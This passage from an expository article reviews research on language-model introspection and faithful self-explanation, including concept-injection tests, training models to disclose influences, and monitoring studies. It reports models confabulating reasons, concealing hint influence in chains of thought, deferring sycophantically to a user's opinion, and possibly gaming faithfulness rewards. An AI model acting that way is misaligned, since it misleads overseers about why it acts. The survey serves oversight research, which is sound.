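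To check whether injections simply make a model more likely to say yes, the researchers asked it unrelated questions to which it normally answers no. The injections did not increase the number of yes answers. Random directions worked much less well, leading to a report in only 9 of 100 trials even at a much greater strength.

The paper sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes. That dependence must be internal, so the model can't have inferred the state from its own earlier words. The model must also register that it is in the state, rather than just name the concept. The evidence for this last condition is only indirect, but the successful trials are good evidence for the other three. So models can sometimes report on an internal state that nobody could infer from the text.

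### Did you mean to say that?

Another of Anthropic's experiments involves something closer to a post-hoc explanation. The researchers showed models a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but replaced each reply with a random word such as "bread". When asked whether they had meant to say that word, the models usually called it an accident.

When the researchers also injected the concept of bread at positions before the reply, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intentional. Injecting it after the reply had no similar effect, so the model's judgment depended partly on activations from before the word appeared. A faithful post-hoc explanation needs this kind of link to earlier computation.

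But the model also made up a reason why the word had come to mind. There was no real reason for it to find, since the researchers had supplied both the word and the apparent intention to say it. Even so, the example shows that a model can use information about an earlier state, in this case that it was about to say "bread", while inventing an explanation of how that state arose.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes a similar result in people. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. In 2021, Rebouillat and colleagues found that such reports combined internal evidence about the decision with outside feedback, and that misleading feedback had more influence when the internal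 evidence was weak. A model's explanation could also be partly drawn from the original computation and partly rebuilt from the answer.

### Noticing a change without knowing what it was

Follow-up studies in 2026 distinguished noticing an injection from naming the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined the components involved in Gemma 3 27B, and *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested models that take both images and text.

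| Study | Model | Reports an injection | Reports it and names the concept | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B, refusal suppressed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
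| *Did I See It or Think It?* | Gemma 3 27B | at least 34.7% | 34.7% | 3 of 972 |
| *Did I See It or Think It?* | Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% | 3.3% | 0 |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, since the studies used different strengths, prompts and scoring. Lederman and Mahowald also left out incoherent replies.

When Qwen3-235B named a specific wrong concept, that concept was "apple" 74.8% of the time. If it could partly identify the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to that concept, but they weren't. Lederman and Mahowald also injected the concept only while Qwen processed the prompt, not while it generated its reply. Qwen detected the injection about as often as before, but with injections in the later layers, it named the right concept much less often. They conclude that models detect that something has changed, and that the continued injection then pushes them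 towards the right word.

The controls also give reason for caution. At one setting where Qwen often reported injections, it also claimed in 29% of coherent replies to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than it made either of these claims, so a tendency to say yes may explain part of the result at that setting, but not all of it.

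*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Gemma 3 27B uses mostly separate mechanisms to notice an injection and to name what was injected. Some features respond to an injection by suppressing other features that promote a default answer of "no". Before post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant), the model reported injections about as often without one as with one. In the post-trained model, suppressing the tendency to refuse requests raised the rate of correct reports from 10.8% to 63.8%. A low rate of correct reports may therefore partly reflect what a model has learned to say about itself.

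In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a test that needs no judge to interpret the replies. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled positions, or at none, without changing the text. The model had to name the position or answer "none", and only its first token counted, so it couldn't use anything it had already written. Average accuracy on the injected trials was 44% for Llama 3.1 8B, 54% for Qwen3-4B and 66% for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions.

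Those figures are for concepts that each model had located well in earlier trials, so they overstate how well the models would do with an arbitrary concept. Llama was also unreliable when there was nothing to find. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, it correctly answered "none" in only 13% of those trials.

Zou and colleagues also traced part of the path from the change to the report. One group of attention heads influenced whether a model reported any position, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select which position it reported. When they redirected the later heads' attention to a different position, that position became the models' most common answer. This is stronger evidence of a link between a model's state and its report than anything in the expert-opinion study, but the models were reporting where a change occurred, not why they gave an answer.

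### Anomalies and ordinary reasons

Singh and colleagues suspect that models detect anything irregular, without distinguishing irregularities in their internal states from those in their input. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model, for example, that it was obsessed with a concept. When the only choices were an injected thought or no intervention, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B classified some of these prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers added manipulation of the text as a third choice, the models still couldn't reliably distinguish it from an injected thought.

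Singh and colleagues also argue that a report can depend on a state without being introspective. A model that classifies the sentiment of a review uses activations that represent sentiment, but nobody would call this introspection. They hold that introspection in the strong sense requires one process to monitor another.

Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change counts as introspective access if the report depends on the change internally and doesn't merely translate it into an answer. Since the text in their test never changed, the signal must have come from the activations. The two positions are partly compatible, because a model could receive a signal from its activations and still fail to distinguish an injection from a strange prompt.

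For explanations of reasoning, a bigger problem is that a mechanism that detects out-of-place activations might miss ordinary reasons. The concept of bread is out of place in a conversation about something else, but the mechanism might detect nothing when a model follows the opinion of an expert mentioned in the question, because that opinion is relevant there.

*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, an essay on these experiments, gives another reason not to generalise from them. A developer could train a model to count the positions at which its activations had been duplicated, and the model would probably become good at this without gaining access to anything else about itself. The essay also argues that models learn mostly by predicting text that others wrote, so little in their training leads them to connect the word "I" with their own activations. Anthropic's paper also suggests that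 several narrow mechanisms are the simplest explanation of its results.

In a test closer to self-explanation, researchers would inject something that changes the model's answer, such as extra weight on one attribute of a patient, and then ask the model for its reasons. If the model named that attribute more often than an observer who had seen only the question and answer, its explanation would have drawn on information that wasn't in the question or answer.

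### What a state carries and what it does

Even a clear result of that kind would leave open whether the explanation is correct. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, from October 2026, argues that a description can identify the right internal state and still be wrong about what that state does.

The paper's main target is a method in which one copy of a model describes an activation in English and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Suppose the description is that the activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and reflects the model deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to rebuild the activation, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the reconstruction score.

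Interventions are a better test, but they don't automatically confirm the role either. Anthropic researchers used this method on a model in a simple game that rewarded even numbers. They edited the description of the model's state so that even numbers were "penalized" instead of "rewarded", converted the edit into a change in the activations, and found that the model's choices changed. They interpreted the description as revealing the model's belief. The paper objects that the choices would also have changed if the state were a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a particular output. The intervention shows that the state carries information about the reward and affects the choice, but not that the state is a belief.

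An intervention can support a claim about a state's role if the claim predicts a result that rival claims don't. The paper's example is a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues had found that features for Texas were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku before it answered Austin. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This result is expected if the model first works out the state and then uses it to find the capital. If the Texas features had been active but played no part in finding the answer, the swap should have made no difference.

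The same standard would apply to the expert's opinion. Suppose a tester finds a state that carries the recommendation of B, and editing it changes both the answer and the explanation. The explanation "I trusted the expert" would fit this result, but so would the mechanism that Gupta and colleagues suggested, in which a cue makes one letter more prominent whoever recommended it. The tester could distinguish the two by attributing the recommendation to a small child. The recommendation should then affect the answer much less if the model was relying on trust in expertise, and about as much as before if the cue was making the letter more prominent.

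## Testing models trained to explain themselves

An intervention test scores each explanation, and a developer can train a model to raise that score. The developer makes an edit, observes whether the answer changes, asks for an explanation, and rewards the model if the explanation reports the effect correctly. The developer doesn't need to know the model's real reasons in advance, because the labels come from the model's own answers. But because the model was trained on the test, a higher score may mean only that it has learned what the test rewards.

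### Turning a test into a reward

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, turned the word-insertion test into a reward. In one of their examples, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say whether this was to be helpful or to take credit. Suppose the model answers "to be helpful", but switches to "to take credit" when the experimenters insert "secretly". Its explanation should then mention "secretly". If the insertion changes nothing, the explanation should leave it out. Write I = 1 if the insertion changed the answer and M = 1 if the explanation names it, and 0 otherwise:

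reward = 1 if M = I, and 0 if not

The insertion had changed the answer in half of the examples, so a model that always named the insertion, or never named it, would receive the reward only half the time.

The experimenters trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on either random words or hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They measured φ, the correlation between whether a word or hint influenced the model and whether the model mentioned it. φ rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen on random words, and to 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen on hints.

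The researchers also trained versions of both models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. These models became much better at the yes/no question, but when asked for an explanation, they still tended to write that the inserted word had no effect. For hints, the paper reports the same two figures, 0.664 and 0.607, for both kinds of training, so one pair may be a copying error.

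### What a model can learn instead

A model can earn most of this reward without any information about what caused its answer. Suppose every question has three options and a hint that points to one of them at random. The model learns a simple rule, which is to mention the hint whenever its answer matches the hint. It then names every hint that moved its answer to the hinted option. It also names about a third of the hints that had no effect, because a third of its answers match by coincidence. With equal numbers of both cases, the rule earns the reward 83% of the time and gives

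φ = (1 − 1/3) / √((1 + 1/3) × (1 − 1/3)) ≈ 0.71

That is higher than any score in the experiments, and following the rule only requires comparing two letters. The scores don't show whether the models learned this rule.

The trained models did well on question sets they had not seen, with scores of up to 0.691, as long as the type of insertion stayed the same. When the type changed, the training mostly failed to carry over. Llama was the exception, scoring 0.178 on hints after training on random words. Cheah and colleagues see this as a sign that Llama had partly learned a general rule about disclosing influences. The evidence is weak because Qwen did not show the same effect, and the effect did not appear when training used hints and testing used random words.

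### New styles of explanation and new cues

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, asked whether training on one style of explanation improves another. Their three styles were listing the most important word, redacting it, and editing the text so that the answer would change. To make training examples, they hid each word in turn and measured how much the probability of the model's answer fell:

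influence of w = p(answer | text) − p(answer | text without w)

The most influential word became the model answer for the first two styles. For the third, the researchers replaced it with a word that favoured another answer.

They trained two versions of Tulu 2, a model based on Llama 2, on 50,000 such examples. An explanation passed if hiding the word, or submitting the edited text, changed the answer. On sentiment questions, the larger version's pass rate rose from 14.0% to 25.5% for listing, from 11.0% to 20.4% for redacting and from 30.3% to 59.5% for editing. Low rates are partly unavoidable because hiding a single word often can't change an answer. Even the examples built from measured influence passed only about 30% of the time for listing and redacting. Training on correct answers to the sentiment questions did not raise the pass rate by a comparable amount.

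Doi and colleagues found that gains from training on one style of explanation carried over to the other two. For example, a model trained only to name the word that supported its answer also became better at changing that word to reverse the answer. This rules out the simplest kind of format learning, because a one-word list and a rewritten sentence have different formats. But all three styles depend on finding the same word. In "I hate waking up early", any reader would pick "hate", so the model may have learned which words usually decide sentiment.

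*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) bases the reward on a second model, the simulator, which reads the chain of thought for a question with a cue and predicts what the model under training would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the model under training rewrites its chain of thought to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts. Successful rewrites become positive training examples, and the originals become negative ones.

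The score balances two rates, so that a model can't do well by blaming the cue every time:

G-mean = √(share of real influences detected × share of non-influences correctly cleared)

For GPT-OSS-120B, the G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. On pairs of sentences, the share of the cue's real influences that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The training used six cues, and the improvement carried over to six that the model had not seen.

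The improvement did not fully carry over to cues that argue against an option, such as a comment in the prompt that marks it as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% on cues that recommend an option but only from 53% to 57% on cues that advise against one, although both kinds changed its answers about equally often. A model that had learned to report whatever changed its answer should have improved on both. Hase and Potts suspect that the models handle negation badly, which would also explain the result.

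In a separate experiment, they replaced the cues with related questions written by a language model, such as a question about the least of something instead of the most. Training then raised the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points. This gain can't be compared directly with the gains of 31 to 48 points, because they are on different scales and the related questions were deliberately chosen to be ones where the simulator and the model disagreed. Still, training on either the cues or the related questions did not help with the other.

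Training can also make a chain of thought accurate by changing how the model reaches its answer. In one example, a user describes eating her husband's last donut and suggests that this was no big deal. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with her. It noted her opinion in its chain of thought but did not write that the opinion had influenced its answer. After training, it wrote that it would normally call the act unacceptable, but "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". The trained model may defer because it has written that it will, even if the original model deferred in some other way.

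### Starting from surprising behaviour

Planted cues are narrow, because the tester chooses both the cause and the effect. Karvonen and colleagues built a pipeline called CHIVE that starts with ordinary prompts and searches for causes nobody planted:

1. Sample 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users.
2. Have a strong language model flag a response that seems surprising.
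3. Have it edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measure how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Have a separate model judge how well the experiments support the proposed cause.

When Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of randomNum(max, min), the pipeline tested several possible causes. The error still occurred in about 93% of runs when the function was shown without the surrounding code, so that code was not the cause. Renaming only "max" reduced the error rate to 17%, and renaming only "min" reduced it to 7%. With the names "upper" and "lower", the error occurred in 57% of runs. The error therefore depended mostly on having two names that together suggest the ends of a range.

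A complete investigation costs one or two dollars. Its experiments become yes/no questions about whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The answer is yes if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and no if it changed it by at most 15. The experimenters trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 of these questions and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. In a separate run, they trained each model to write out the behaviour's causes in full.

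Neither kind of training used planted hints, so hints made a good test. In one version, a user described a personal dispute and added an opinion about who was in the wrong. The experimenters kept only cases where the model's verdict agreed with the user's, then checked whether the model would have given the same verdict without the opinion. The rule of comparing two letters doesn't work here, because every answer matches the hint.

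| Model and task | Blamed the opinion when it had mattered | Blamed it when it had not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, yes/no question, before training | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, yes/no question, after | 82% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, written explanation, before | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, written explanation, after | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, written explanation, before | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, written explanation, after | 61% | 31% |

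Training raised the rate at which Qwen3-8B's explanations mentioned the user's opinion from 1% to 84% (first column), but the model cited the opinion almost as often when it had made no difference. The first column alone therefore doesn't show that the explanations became far more faithful. Qwen3-8B had learned to cite a feature of the prompt, but not to pick the right one. The larger model did learn something about when the opinion mattered.

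Training on yes/no questions generalised much better. Both models improved on planted hints, on new investigations, and on prompts from an automated tool for provoking bad behaviour. On those prompts, they did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. The written explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the models confidently proposed specific edits that often made no difference.

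### When training changes the behaviour

Suppose a model claims to ignore users' opinions but in fact follows them. Training can fix the mismatch by changing the claim or by making the model ignore opinions. Both are useful, but only the first improves the model's explanation. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to a model's rules for refusing requests. Training the stated rules to fit the behaviour raised the accuracy of another model's predictions of refusals from 36% to 92%. Training the behaviour to fit the rules lowered the model's failure rate on a set of harmful requests from 15.0% to 0.5%.

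The same thing can happen unintentionally. On two of the four datasets in Hase and Potts's experiment with related questions, a simulator that never saw the chain of thought also improved, so the model's answers had become easier to predict. Before training, Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions mattered. They did not update these labels afterwards or measure how much the models' answers had changed. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from answers shifting towards the old labels.

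Fixed labels create another problem, because a model whose behaviour changes during training is learning to describe an earlier version of itself. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that explanations can nevertheless follow the new behaviour. They gave Qwen3-8B exam questions with a hint and trained it to say how its answer would change without the hint. All the labels came from the original model. A penalty kept the trained model's answers close to the original ones:

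loss = explanation error + λ · D(original ‖ current)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two versions' answer probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The answers still drifted somewhat, so some of the old labels were wrong for the current model. In those cases, the explanations matched the current model's behaviour 79% of the time (82% for verdicts on personal disputes and 63% for refusals). Without the penalty, the answers drifted much further, and the explanations matched the original model better than the current one.

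Guo and colleagues then added training on nonsense questions about invented things, without explanations. Afterwards, the model correctly explained its answers to these questions 90.5% of the time. A version without the nonsense training predicted those answers no better than chance.

The researchers propose that coupling requires the labels to agree with the model's current behaviour most of the time. When they replaced a share of the labels with random wrong ones, coupling appeared if at least 70% were right and collapsed at 60%. But it also appeared when every label came from Llama 3.1 8B, whose labels matched the original Qwen's in only 53% of cases. The 70% threshold therefore can't apply to every kind of wrong label. Random errors may do more damage than another model's consistent ones. The researchers also found conflicting evidence when they varied the learning rate, and they call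 their account incomplete.

### A fair test after training

These results suggest five checks for anyone who wants to know what a model has learned:

1. **Unseen kinds of cause.** A new wording of the professor's opinion is too easy. A model trained on cues that recommend an answer should also face cues that argue against one, and causes such as a misleading name in a piece of code.
2. **Unseen tasks.** The test should include subjects and answer formats that were absent from training.
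3. **Edits with no effect.** The tester should report how often the model blames an edit that changed nothing, including cases where the answer happens to match the cue. The score also needs a baseline. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, point out that if edits change only 5% of answers, a model can score 95% by always predicting no change. They subtract the score of such a fixed guess.
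4. **A second model trained on the same data.** If it predicts the first model equally well, the gain doesn't require anything that only the first model has.
5. **A check on behaviour.** The tester should run the original and edited inputs again on the trained model, score its explanations against the new answers, and report how many answers changed and whether the model now follows cues more or less often.

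For the last check, a penalty like Guo and colleagues' can limit how much the training changes the model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues tried one on Qwen3-8B and found that the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts hardly changed. The penalty did not improve the model's predictions, but the result suggests that a developer could add this training to a finished model with little effect on its normal behaviour.

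### Better access or better guessing

A trained model may explain itself better because it has learned to draw on information about its own processing, or because it has learned from thousands of examples what it tends to do, as any observer could. Studies that compare it with a second model to distinguish these possibilities disagree.

Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 23,944 examples of Qwen's behaviour, then trained both on examples of Llama's. In both cases, the other model predicted the behaviour as well as the model that produced it did. Zeng and colleagues trained models from three families on questions about their own behaviour and also found no consistent advantage for models predicting themselves. An earlier study by Belinda Li and collaborators did find an advantage with the same Qwen and Llama models, but only for planted hints. Karvonen and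 colleagues suggest that on more varied data, a model must first learn its general tendencies, and that any benefit from access to its own workings would appear only with more training.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the largest advantage. It trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions, in a separate "observer" role, about what the model does in its normal role as an assistant. It then tested whether the observer could detect, for example, that the assistant had changed its judgment to please a user. The observer scored 0.907 on average, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647.

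This gap probably overstates the benefit of access. Another outside model, without this training, scored 0.828 from the transcripts alone, so the two trained outside models were poor comparisons. The gap between 0.907 and 0.828 is fairer, but it mixes the effect of access with that of training. The researchers leave open whether the observer reads the assistant's internal states or has learned to model its behaviour.

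Guo and colleagues controlled for ability by training a copy of the original Qwen3-8B to explain the drifted model. The copy was right 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the drifted model itself. They also patched activations from one question into another. Patches that changed the answer tended to change the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89.

These results suggest that the model uses more than general knowledge of its habits, but they can be explained without access to the computation behind an earlier answer. The explanation prompt contains the whole exam question, so a model can work through it again, ignoring the hint, to find out what it would answer without it. The model does this with its current parameters, so the result reflects any change in its behaviour, which a different model's answer can't do. Answering the question again would also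 explain the results on nonsense questions, since only a model that had learned the invented answers could produce them again. It is also consistent with the patching result, because a model that solves the question twice would use the same activations both times.

Solving the question again is a good way for a model to predict its answer, but it can fail to explain why the model gave a particular answer. To test whether a trained model explains itself this way, a tester could inject a cause into its activations while it answers, then remove it before asking for the explanation. A model that solves the question again would describe its usual behaviour and miss the injected cause.
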